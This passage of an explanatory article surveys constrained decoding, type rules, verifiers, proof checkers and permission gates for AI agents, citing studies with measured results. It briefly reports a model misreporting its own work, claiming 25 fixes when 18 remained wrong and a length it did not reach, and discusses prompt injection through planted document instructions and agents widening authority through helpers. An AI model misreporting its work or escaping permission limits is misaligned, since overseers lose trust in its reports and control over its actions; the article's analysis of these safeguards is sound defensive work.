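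In the main suite, right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, but the first figure includes right answers in broken JSON, which the next program could not have used. The share of usable right answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. That small change is an average of very different results. The two Qwen models lost 6.1 and 12.6 points, while SmolLM2, which had written poor JSON without a mask, gained about 16. The suite was also too hard to be very informative, since the models got almost nothing right on two of its five kinds of task, with or without the mask.

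The calendar test avoids both problems, because the model wrote valid JSON every time in both conditions and did well without the mask. For each of 200 meeting requests, it had to fill in a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Correct bookings fell from 183 to 96 when the schema was enforced. In one case, the model was asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and got the date, time, attendee and topic right, but entered a duration of 180 minutes. The schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards, so a calendar program would have booked three hours. All 104 failures with the schema enforced included a wrong duration, and 102 had no other error.

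Verma ran a similar test and found no such loss. The models had to respond to requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard by naming a function and its arguments, and a program compared each call with the expected one. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema did not change their accuracy, which was 55.5% and 54.5%. Qwen3-8B wrote valid calls 84.5% of the time. Enforcing the schema raised this to 100% and raised the model's accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests the gain likely came from calls that had been right in substance but malformed.

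Verma also gave the models requests that none of the available functions could handle. Mistral 7B called a function anyway in 54% of these cases. Such a call can still satisfy its schema, because the mistake is calling any function at all.

### Does the calendar result contradict the theorem?

Verma's result fits the theory for a model that already writes valid output, but Ray's calendar result does not. The theorem concerns single permitted strings, but a stronger claim follows if the mask permits every output the model writes by itself. The mask then never removes a token the model would have picked, so it should change nothing. All 200 of the unmasked calendar outputs were valid, so probably fewer than 1.5% of such outputs are invalid in general. A mask that removed only invalid outputs could therefore lower accuracy by at most about 1.5 points, but Ray measured a loss of 43.5.

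The two conditions must have differed in something besides the removal of invalid outputs. No experiment has yet identified what it was, so the explanations below are analysis rather than experimental findings.

The mask may have been narrower than the check for validity. The same booking can take many forms as a string, because JSON allows fields in any order and extra spaces between them. A program that checks a finished output ignores these differences, but a decoding tool may permit only one order or one style of spacing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes the duration first in 98% of its outputs and the date first in the other 2%:

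| Order of fields | Right duration | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|
| Duration first | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Date first | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every output passes the check, and 91% are right. If the mask permits only the date-first order, the right and wrong versions each get a probability of 0.50, so accuracy falls to 50%. As in the earlier example of answers written as sentences or as JSON, this is consistent with the theorem, under which only the permitted string counts as right.

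Nguyen and colleagues showed that a loss of this kind can happen. They asked four models whether film reviews were positive or negative and told them to reply with one of those two words. A mask then permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points, although the permitted words could still express every right answer. A mask that permitted only the two requested words had almost no effect.

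The software that runs the model is another possible cause. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's score on a mathematics test varied by 16.6 points across five serving programs, with the same weights and prompts. Ray repeated part of the main suite on a second serving program, which needed a patch before it would run. The Qwen results held, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed. Ray did not repeat the calendar test on the second program. An error in the decoding tool, or different sampling settings in the two conditions, could also have caused the loss.

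Ray gives the prompt and the schema for the calendar test but not the sampling temperature or the full outputs, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. Feeding the 183 correct unmasked bookings through the mask, token by token, would test this directly. If the mask rejected many of them, it was narrower than the schema, but if it accepted them all, the cause would lie in the software or its settings. Whatever the cause, turning on the constraint led to 87 more wrong bookings, and the validity check caught none of them.

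### Spare capacity

Results in the wider literature are also mixed. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helps base models, which have learned only to continue text. Models further trained to follow instructions often did worse with it on generation tasks. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro found in *Lost in Formatting* that changing only the output format could shift scores for extracting information from text by more than 40%.

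Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, hypothesizes that such disagreements arise because keeping track of brackets, field names and quotation marks uses some of the limited capacity a model needs for reasoning. A model with capacity to spare would then lose no accuracy, and one near its limit would lose a lot. Fan tested this by instructing models to use a format, without grammar masks, so the results concern the effect on accuracy of producing a format rather than the effect of a bound.

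On a set of school mathematics problems that were easy for all four of Fan's main models, answering in JSON instead of free text changed accuracy by no more than four points. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. The JSON instructions were much longer than the free-text prompt, which could have lowered accuracy by itself, so Fan also tested a long prompt that asked for the same steps in ordinary prose. Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7% with that prompt and GPT-4o-mini 53.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the loss.

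Much of Haiku 4.5's loss occurred because Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of the model's JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, less than five points below free text. This explains much of the difference between Fan, who found a very large loss in Haiku 4.5, and Lee and colleagues, who found none. But GPT-4o-mini's replies all fitted within the original limit, and raising it barely helped, so that model's loss fits the capacity hypothesis better.

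Accuracy also fell as the schema grew. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a schema that had one field for reasoning, 47.1% with a medium-sized schema and 36.3% with the full one. The larger schemas came with longer prompts and deeper nesting, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences lowered accuracy.

The evidence for the hypothesis is still indirect, because Fan cannot observe capacity inside a commercial model and has to infer it from performance. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy in free text, so their remaining capacity could not be measured by accuracy alone. Fan instead cites the length of their answers. On problems that both solved, Sonnet 4.6 typically used 94 tokens and Haiku 4.5 used 665. Sonnet 4.6's immunity is also less certain than it first appeared. When Fan later repeated the test with the full schema, Sonnet 4.6 scored 60% and 63% instead of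 93%. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the vendor's software, since the model's scores in the other conditions stayed the same.

Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The gap of seven problems could be chance, so it is weak evidence against Lee and colleagues' finding that newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy. However, their tests may have been too easy for those models to reveal a loss.

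### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

A model can usually avoid most of the accuracy loss, whatever its cause, by working out the answer before writing it in the required format. The simplest way to allow this is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. In one of Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text and 17.0% when the JSON had room only for an answer. Adding one reasoning field raised the score to 58.7%.

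A reasoning field still makes the model reason inside the format. Three other methods let it finish reasoning first:

- When Lee and colleagues compared the two-step method with producing the format directly, it was significantly better in 42 of 72 combinations of model, test and format, and significantly worse in two.
- Some models can write a hidden draft, often called thinking, before the visible reply. This was better in 43 of the 72 combinations but worse in 11, and it did not restore the quality of creative and other open-ended writing.
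- *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that needs only one request. The model reasons in ordinary text until it produces a trigger token, and only then does the mask take effect.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the trigger method with reasoning inside JSON, using format and validity constraints in both cases. On the last-letter test, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0% when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON. Reasoning first helped most in some of the weaker models, as the capacity hypothesis predicts.

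With these methods, the final answer must still satisfy the same schema, and only the model's working is unconstrained. The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the conversion can introduce new mistakes, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. Conversion also does not correct a wrong answer. When Ray repackaged the unmasked calendar bookings after the model had finished, all 200 satisfied the schema, but the 17 that had been wrong were still wrong.

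## Type rules, verifiers and proof checkers

A JSON schema like the one in Ray's calendar test carries little information about the right answer. Other rules exclude far more wrong answers because the people who wrote them put knowledge of the task into them. The system then gives more right answers, although the model knows no more than before.

Suppose the shop asks a model to write the refund program itself, as a function that takes an order with a broken item and returns an amount. The table lists four kinds of check, from weakest to strongest.

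| Check | What a function that passes is sure to do | A wrong function that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and type rules | Use only names that exist, and return a number | Returns twice the price of the broken item |
| Preconditions | Take the required earlier steps, such as finding the order, before paying | Finds the order, then pays the wrong amount |
| Test suite | Return the expected amount for every order in the tests | Returns 40 dollars for every order, if every test item cost 40 |
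| Proof checker | Satisfy a formal statement for every possible order | Always returns 0, if the statement is only "never more than the price" |

### Scope and type rules during generation

In many programming languages, every value has a type, such as number or string (text), and type rules state which operations each type allows. Scope rules state where in a program each name is available. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects code that breaks either kind of rule. Language models often break these rules. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in its tests, on average 94% of compile errors came from failed type checks and only 6% from bad syntax. A mask that enforces a grammar can prevent only the syntax errors.

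Mündler and colleagues built a decoder that enforces types in TypeScript, a typed form of the web language JavaScript. In one problem, the model CodeLlama 34B had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` was a number, but `parseInt` requires a string. Without a constraint, the model continued with `, 10)` and the program did not compile. The decoder checks whether `num` can still become part of an expression of type string by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From a number, the member `toString` leads to a function, and calling that function gives a string. The decoder therefore rejected the comma and accepted `.toString()`, and the model completed the program correctly.

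Checking every token in the vocabulary would be too slow, so the decoder draws one token, checks it, and draws again only if the check fails. With the smallest model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The median time to write a program rose by 39% on one set of problems and 52% on the other, averaged over six open-weight models.

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems with unit tests. A program is functionally correct if it passes all the tests for its problem, which is a stricter standard than compiling. The table gives both measures for four of the models on HumanEval, where each model wrote 636 programs.

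| Model | Compile errors, no constraint | Compile errors, types enforced | Passed tests, no constraint | Passed tests, types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1% | 30.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0% | 43.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6% | 81.8% |

Across all six models, compile errors on these problems fell by 75%. Functional correctness rose by an average of only 3.5% relative to its starting value over the two sets. For Gemma 2 2B, 59 more programs compiled but only about 7 more passed their tests, so the other 52 or so compiled but were still wrong. With stronger models, more of the newly compiling programs were correct. Over both sets, Gemma 2 27B had 26 programs that compiled only with types enforced, and 17 of them were correct. The gain was also larger when models had to repair programs that had failed to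 compile. Gemma 2 2B's success rate on HumanEval repairs rose from 11.6% to 20.9%.

In one of the repaired programs, DeepSeek Coder 33B had to find a number's largest divisor. It wrote a loop that returned the first divisor it found, but the function returned nothing if the loop found none. The type rule requires a number in every case, so the decoder did not let the function end there. The model then added `return 1`, which was the correct value, though the type rule would have accepted any number.

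The design of the experiment favoured the constraint. Because the decoder covers only part of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated only the rest. A program that does not compile cannot pass any tests, so regenerating these programs could raise functional correctness but not lower it. It also gave them a second attempt, which the unconstrained condition did not allow.

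### When the checker rejects valid programs

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same decoder on the same six models but applied it to every program from the start. On HumanEval, at the lowest temperature (the setting for randomness in sampling), functional correctness fell from 82.3% to 72.3% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 35.7% to 32.0% for Gemma 2 2B. Unconstrained generation did significantly better in 22 of 24 combinations of model, problem set and temperature, with no significant difference in the other two. In one of those two, CodeLlama 34B at the highest temperature, the share of programs that compiled rose from 85.5% to 92.0% while the share that passed their tests went from 40.8% to 39.4%.

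The decoder rejects some valid programs. For example, it does not support forward references, which are calls to a function that the program defines further down. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 HumanEval programs that compiled, and the decoder's type checker rejected 982 of them. One of these counted palindromic numbers by calling a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down. Under the constraint, the model wrote `is`, was blocked from completing that name, and wrote `isNaN` instead, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiled but was wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens, which Biagiola and colleagues counted as a failure. Such cases made up only 3.5% of Qwen2.5 32B's constrained programs, so they explain at most about a third of its loss.

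The theorem about masking does not cover these right answers, because the decoder did not permit them. To test the explanation, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a configuration file format with syntax simple enough for a complete checker. With the checker, the share of files that exactly matched the reference rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already made almost no syntax errors. The researchers also tested stricter rules and found that forbidding comments did no harm. Forbidding the optional space before an equals sign still left a permitted way to write every configuration, but Qwen3-Coder-Next's share of exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because the model ran out of time.

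*Language Models Need Some Space* (2026) also reports that overly strict acceptance rules can make a model worse at writing functionally correct code. Using the real compiler avoids part of this problem because nobody has to write a partial copy of it. *LLM-Based Rust Code Generation with On-the-Fly Compiler Feedback* describes a way to do this for Rust, in which a small program turns unfinished code into a complete program that the ordinary compiler can check immediately. In tests with commercial and open-weight models, the method preserved or improved compile rates and functional correctness.

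Some researchers check only whether the output is valid. Nagy and colleagues tested their general framework, ChopChop, on 72 TypeScript problems at five temperatures. CodeLlama 13B produced code that compiled in 259 of 360 runs with no constraint, 236 with a grammar and 319 with type rules. The grammar did worse than no constraint because it covered only a small part of TypeScript. These counts are good evidence that the type rules reduce compile errors, but a program that compiles may still fail its task.

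A rule can also guarantee that a program will run safely to the end. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) wanted a model to write new mechanics for a video game while people were playing it, with no programmer there to fix mistakes. They designed a typed variant of the scripting language Lua and restricted both its features and the game functions that a script can call. With these restrictions, every script that the decoder completes will terminate and run without an error. Li and colleagues call such scripts semantically correct, meaning that they obey scope and type rules, but a script with this guarantee could still make the game unwinnable.

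### Preconditions in plans

A plan for a household robot is a list of actions, most of which have preconditions. To put a plate in a dishwasher, the robot must be holding the plate and the door must be open. Language models often leave out the steps needed to meet these preconditions. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) enforces the preconditions during generation with two linked sets of rules. One set works on tokens and ensures that every action has the right form. The other works on whole actions and tracks facts such as what the robot is holding, which doors are open and whether the plan has reached the goal. If the door is closed, putting the plate in has probability zero, so the model has to open the door first. The system also weights each permitted action by the estimated chance that the plan can still be completed, which is the correction to plain masking described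 earlier.

Llama 3.1 8B by itself completed none of 100 simulated household tasks, and only one of its plans ran to the end. Enforcing the format alone changed neither number. With the preconditions and goals enforced as well, all 100 plans ran to the end and 47 completed the task. The other 53 were valid, in that the simulator carried out every step, but they left the task unfinished.

An experiment on 342 tasks in VirtualHome, another simulated home, shows where the improvement came from. Yidou-Weng and colleagues removed the language model and had an ordinary search program look for any plan the rules allowed.

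| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with a mask for format | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Search over permitted plans, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Llama 3 8B with all constraints | 97.7% | 90.4% |

Most of the fourfold improvement from the first row to the last comes from knowledge that people wrote into the rules, not from better planning by the model. The rules reach 83.8% with no language model, and the model's common sense adds about seven points. On one set of tasks from a different benchmark, BEHAVIOR, the search without a model reached the goal in 52% of cases, against 36% for the constrained model. Weak rules can let through useless plans, as the second row shows. Under the format mask, the model tended to write the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing.

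The guarantee covers only the preconditions someone has encoded. VirtualHome's task descriptions supplied 82% of them and BEHAVIOR's only 24%, so for BEHAVIOR the researchers took the rest from a public catalogue of objects and a few general rules. The resulting rules were also sometimes too strict, rejecting 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans. On a real robot arm, all 60 plans met their preconditions, but the arm completed only 51 of the tasks because its vision or grasp failed on the others. The rules rely on the camera software's description of the scene, so if the software mistakes a closed door for an open one, a plan can satisfy every rule and still fail.

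### Test suites and repeated attempts

A test suite is a list of inputs with the expected output for each. A program that passes gave those outputs on those inputs, but any conclusion about other inputs depends on how well the tests represent them. A program that is wrong on a fraction q of all inputs passes t randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − q)^t. A refund function that is wrong for 2% of orders would pass 50 random tests 36% of the time and 150 random tests 5% of the time.

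Tests need a finished program, so they cannot easily guide each token as a type rule can. Engineers use them as verifiers instead and have the model try again after each rejection, as in rejection sampling. This is generate-and-check. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the system succeeds with probability

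1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the formula gives 92%, so a model that is right one time in twenty becomes part of a system that is right about nine times in ten, with no change to its weights. The system needs more computing time, because a right answer takes an average of 20 attempts. Unlike a rule that guides generation, a verifier can only select from what the model already produces, so if p is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of attempts.

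The average value of p can be misleading because p varies between requests. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, 50 attempts at each will solve about 92 of them. If it always solves 5 of them and never solves the other 95, the average is still 5%, but retrying won't solve any more. Retrying also helps only if the attempts differ. With greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the prompt has to change.

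A verifier that accepts some wrong answers changes the result much more. Let f be the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and suppose it still accepts all the right ones. Of all attempts, a share p are right and accepted and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

For p = 0.05 and f = 0.05 this is 0.05 / 0.0975, or about 51%. The system stops at the first answer that passes, so allowing more attempts does not raise this figure. With up to 50 attempts it delivers an answer to 99% of requests, and about half of those answers are wrong. The same verifier looks much better or worse with a different model or a different task:

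| Chance that one attempt is right | Share of accepted answers that are right, if 5% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

Generate-and-check is most tempting when the model is usually wrong, but that is also when the verifier must be most accurate. For 98% of accepted answers to be right when the model is right only 5% of the time (p = 0.05), the verifier could accept only about one in every thousand wrong answers.

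### Proof checkers and formal statements

A proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only a finite list. To use a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq, someone writes a claim in a formal language, for example that no order's refund exceeds its price. A person or a model then writes a proof in the same language, and the checker compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. If every step follows, the claim is true given its stated assumptions. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, so a proof checker is an excellent verifier for a model that is often wrong. For the formal claim, f is practically zero, so the system can make thousands of attempts and keep one that passes.

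The checker certifies the formal statement. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026), which enforces safety rules while a model writes C programs, shows both the value and the limit of this. It targets three errors that C compilers often let through: following a pointer that leads nowhere, dividing by zero, and reading a variable that has no value yet. If the model writes `16 / num`, the system permits the division only when the earlier code ensures that `num` is not zero. It checks this by sending a logical question to a solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample.

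Maghera and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete if the solver always gives an answer, and they checked the core theorems in Rocq, so an engineer can rely on those theorems without working through the argument. In tests with CodeLlama 13B, however, the solver timed out on between 22% and 25% of questions, with a limit of five seconds each. The researchers let the model continue in those cases, hoping that a later check would settle the question, so some code stayed unverified for a while. Rejecting every token that the solver could not settle would have kept the output safe but also blocked some good programs. The theorems hold either way, but because they assume that the solver always answers, they don't guarantee that every program from these runs was safe.

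A formal statement can also be true but rule out very little. The claim that a refund never exceeds the price holds for a function that always returns 0, and a checker will accept the proof. A claim can even be vacuous, meaning that its conditions can never all be met. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that the function refunds the full price of every broken item, but mistakenly limits the claim to orders delivered both before and after the date of the complaint. No such order exists, so the claim holds for any function. Mathematics has the same problem. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem copied from a textbook without allowing for this may not mean the same thing as the original.

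Searching for proofs can make mistranslated statements more common among the proved results than among the statements attempted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team translates 100 conjectures into a formal language and gets 10 of them wrong in a way that makes them trivially true. If a model proves 30% of the 90 faithful statements and all 10 faulty ones, the team has 37 checked proofs, and 10 of them, or 27%, prove statements the team didn't intend. Running the proof checker again would not find these errors, because the proofs are valid. Someone has to compare each formal statement with the original conjecture.

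A constraint can come close to guaranteeing a correct program if somebody already has one to use as the specification. In another test of ChopChop, Nagy and colleagues gave a model a short program and asked for an equivalent one. Under the equivalence rule, the decoder permitted only programs that a set of algebraic rules could turn into the original. CodeLlama 13B produced an equivalent program in 13 of 100 runs with no constraint, 15 with a grammar and 80 with the equivalence rule. Under the grammar, CodeLlama 7B wrote an English sentence that happened to parse as a series of function calls, which the equivalence rule would exclude.

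### Checking an answer and asking for a rewrite

Most requests to a model come with no formal statement or reference answer, but some parts of them are still easy to check, such as a word limit or a required number of items. Yuan (2026), in *Logical AI OS*, evaluated a system that checks these parts. Fixed rules extract the checkable requests from the user's message, and a separate program checks the answer against them. If the answer fails a check, the system sends the model a list of what it missed and asks for a rewrite. For length, the system can also count while the model writes and control when it may stop. Yuan tested four models from the Qwen family, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 329 prompts in Chinese.

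The number of answers that met every request the system had extracted rose from 167 to 259 for the smallest model and from 215 to 281 for the largest. But when Yuan told two of the models only to answer again and meet all the requirements, without saying which they had missed, the numbers rose by just 2 and 6.

Yuan looked separately at 72 prompts with a length requirement. The model alone met it on 12 of them, but all 72 came from a sample in which the model had already failed at least one request, so this is not its usual success rate. Of three versions of the system, the one that had the model change only the faulty part of an answer met the length requirement on 60 prompts, and the one that had it rewrite the whole answer met it on 55. The most cautious version, which used a repaired answer only if it met every request and otherwise returned the original, met it on 40.

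Rewriting often made the content worse. Two AI models judged, without knowing the source, whether answers from the smallest and largest models were usable. Depending on the judge and the model, rewriting the whole answer made 52% to 78% of the usable answers unusable. The figure was 41% to 65% when only the faulty part was changed, and 21% to 28% for the cautious version. In each sample of 60 answers, at most three went from unusable to usable. The checker measured length and format, so it could not detect when an answer of the right length had become worse. These percentages come only from prompts that triggered a repair, and the two judges agreed only moderately, but both found far more damage than improvement.

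The checker made mistakes too. Yuan had the same two AI models audit a sample of its verdicts. Among 94 cases in which the checker had reported a violation involving the structure of an answer, such as the number of items, the first auditor judged only 30 verdicts correct. It found that the checker had measured wrongly in 49 cases, for example by failing to recognise a numbered list, and that the system had misread the request in the other 15. The length count also had a loophole at first, because it included polite remarks to the user and sentences the model had copied and pasted. Yuan corrected the checker and reran the tests. The figures above for length and for requests met come from the corrected version.

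Asking the model whether it had complied would not have been a good substitute. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model reported fixing 25 items, but 18 were still wrong. Another answer contained the claim that it exceeded the required 501 characters, but it had 438.

Turning a user's words into checkable rules is the same task as turning a conjecture into a formal statement, and Yuan measured how often it failed. On two sets of sentences with unfamiliar wording, the system recognised 63% and 84% of the requests. It also mistook 15% of the sentences that only looked like requests, such as remarks about what somebody else had said, for real ones. A missed request leaves part of the answer unchecked, while a false detection can trigger a rewrite of an answer that had nothing wrong with it.

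## Permission checks on an agent's actions

A system like Yuan's can discard a faulty answer and ask for another, but a shop may be unable to take back a payment. When a model acts through tools, engineers can add a bound like the refund limit by putting a permission check between the model's proposed action and the tool that carries it out.

### One refund request, step by step

The shop's model reads a complaint about a broken 40-dollar item and proposes an action. It writes the proposal as a structured record so a program can read each part separately. The checker then compares the record with the permission the shop has given this agent.

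| Test | What the shop permits | This request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent `refunds-1` | Signed with that agent's key |
| Operation | Refunds only | Refund |
| Resource | Orders of the customer in this conversation | Order 5512, which belongs to that customer |
| Amount | Up to 100 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Expiry | Until 15:00 today | Received at 14:20 |

If every test passes, the checker forwards the request to the payment program. Otherwise, it refuses and returns the reason. Either way, it logs the request, the decision and the time. The checker relies on the signature, the order database and its own clock, because the model could write anything in the record. As with the simple limit, a 90-dollar refund on this order would pass.

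### Scoped and revocable permissions

A permission is scoped if it covers only a named operation on a named resource within stated limits. It is revocable if its owner can withdraw it before it expires. Many agents instead hold a login that works for a whole session. An outsider who can influence the model, for example by planting instructions in a document it reads, may be able to use everything the login allows. The model's skill does not limit this access. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a weak model can hold broad credentials.

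*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces the standing login with a signed permit for each request, which it calls a capability token, using "capability" in its older security sense. The permit names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the declared purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the paper's sample rule for bank transfers, a permit lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

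The system issues a permit only if seven conditions hold:

- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the declared purpose for that tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds any permits that this one requires.
- The new permit would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

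Just before the tool runs, a separate gateway checks the permit's signature, expiry time and remaining calls, and whether anyone has revoked it. The gateway also checks that the agent, action and resource match the permit. The model states its own purpose, so the declaration is not evidence of honesty. The declaration only prevents the agent from reusing a permit for a different declared purpose.

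An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but only by narrowing it. If a parent permit covers action a on resource r, with b calls, expiry time e and d further delegations allowed, a child permit must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

An agent with five calls until 15:00 could give a helper two calls until 14:30, but not six calls or access to another account. This rule prevents an agent from escaping its limits by having a helper act with wider ones. The original permit therefore sets the most that any single permit derived from it can allow. The gateway checks every link back to the original, so revoking a parent permit also disables its children. In controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session. However, the inequalities compare only one child permit with its parent. By themselves,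 they would not stop an agent with five calls from giving five calls to each of three helpers, so limiting the total requires a shared count.

An agent can also lose permissions during use. Its trust score starts at 0.8 by default. A refusal or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. Three anomalies in a row lower a new agent's score to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second and all its permissions after the third. The sample rule for transfers requires a score of 0.8, so one refusal bars a new agent from transfers until it has had 79 normal outcomes, even if the refusal was a mistake.

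*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* bases such changes on evidence about the agent. A responsible person sets a limit on the agent's authority, which rises or falls within that limit depending on which evidence is valid and applies to current conditions. For instance, a firm may have tested a trading agent only in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer support independent trading, and the system might restrict the agent to recommendations, even though the agent is as capable as it was before.

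Such a change must also apply to actions already waiting. For example, the system may approve an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and queue it. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the trading limit and creates version 42. A program that checked only for an approval would send the order. The proposed system compares version numbers just before sending the order, rejects it and requires a new decision. The tests covered this case, but only in one domain, with a simulated broker.

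### Two boundaries and a single gate

A permission check controls only the actions that reach it. *The Two Boundaries* (Alan McCann, April 2026) examines those that don't by comparing what a system can do, given its tools and connections, with what its rules cover. Differences between the two leave an ungoverned region, where the system can act but no rule applies, and an empty one, where rules cover actions the system can't take. McCann has an interest in the paper's conclusion because he works for Mashin, a company whose workflow software follows the design the paper recommends.

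| Region | Example in the shop | What the rules achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Possible and covered | Card refunds, which pass through the checker | They can stop a refund of 400 dollars |
| Possible but not covered (ungoverned) | Store credit, issued by a tool that bypasses the checker | Nothing, so 400 dollars of credit goes out |
| Covered but not possible (empty) | A ban on cash refunds, which the agent has no way to pay | Nothing, because there is nothing to stop |

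McCann calls the empty region "theater". Rules there may satisfy a regulator or prepare for a future tool, but they can also make a system look better protected than it is.

τ²-bench is a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy for its airline tasks states twice that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so an agent can cancel a ticket that it should not. The study closed this gap with a gate at the one point that every tool call already passed through.

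*The Two Boundaries* proposes building whole systems this way. Programs could compute freely but could only describe effects, such as a payment or a message. Only a single gate could carry them out, so even a new tool would be subject to the gate from its first use. If a system instead watches each known route separately, small gaps add up. If 1% of actions escape the check, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 100 actions escapes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

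The airline experiment shows that engineers can sometimes add such a gate later as an extra layer, if all actions already share one entry point. The paper says they cannot, and this objection is much stronger for an agent that runs its own code with an open network connection, because its actions have no shared entry point.

McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, uses a proof checker to show that every program run through a model of the gate is "safe" in a defined sense. The definition permits input or output only while a flag is true. The flag starts as false, any governance check sets it to true whatever the result, and nothing sets it back. A program that was refused at its first check and then paid one refund after another would still satisfy the definition. The theorem therefore shows only that no input or output happens before the first check. The gate's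 construction provides protection that this safety property alone would not ensure, because the gate wraps every action in checks and never performs an action that fails one.

A proof about a model of the software also doesn't rule out mistakes in the software itself. When McCann compared Mashin's running system with its formal description on random inputs, the 188th input exposed a bug in the permission logic that ordinary tests had missed. After the bug was fixed, the two agreed on more than 70,000 random sequences.

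The claim that a single gate makes the two boundaries identical is too strong. An action can pass through the gate without any useful rule applying to it, and a gate that allowed everything would still count as covering everything. The design also doesn't eliminate empty rules. On this point, McCann argues that programs in the system can carry out any computation, but the ability to compute anything doesn't give an agent a way to hand over cash. A single gate does provide one place where a rule, once someone writes it, will apply to every action.

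### What Rice's theorem rules out

*The Two Boundaries* supports the case for a gate with Henry Rice's 1953 theorem. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For example, no tool can always tell in advance whether a program will ever break the shop's limit by paying more than 100 dollars. For any program P that makes no payments, we can write a new program that runs P and then pays 400 dollars. The new program breaks the limit if and only if P finishes, so a tool that could always predict violations could also tell whether any such P finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

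The theorem does not prevent a tool from giving correct answers about many particular programs. A tool can also reject every program it cannot prove safe, as type checkers do, although it will then reject some good ones. Nor does the theorem prevent a gate from checking one concrete request. The gate can decide whether 400 is more than 100 without predicting what the program that wrote the number will do. *The Two Boundaries* draws this distinction between predicting a program's behavior and checking a request, and bases its proposal on it.

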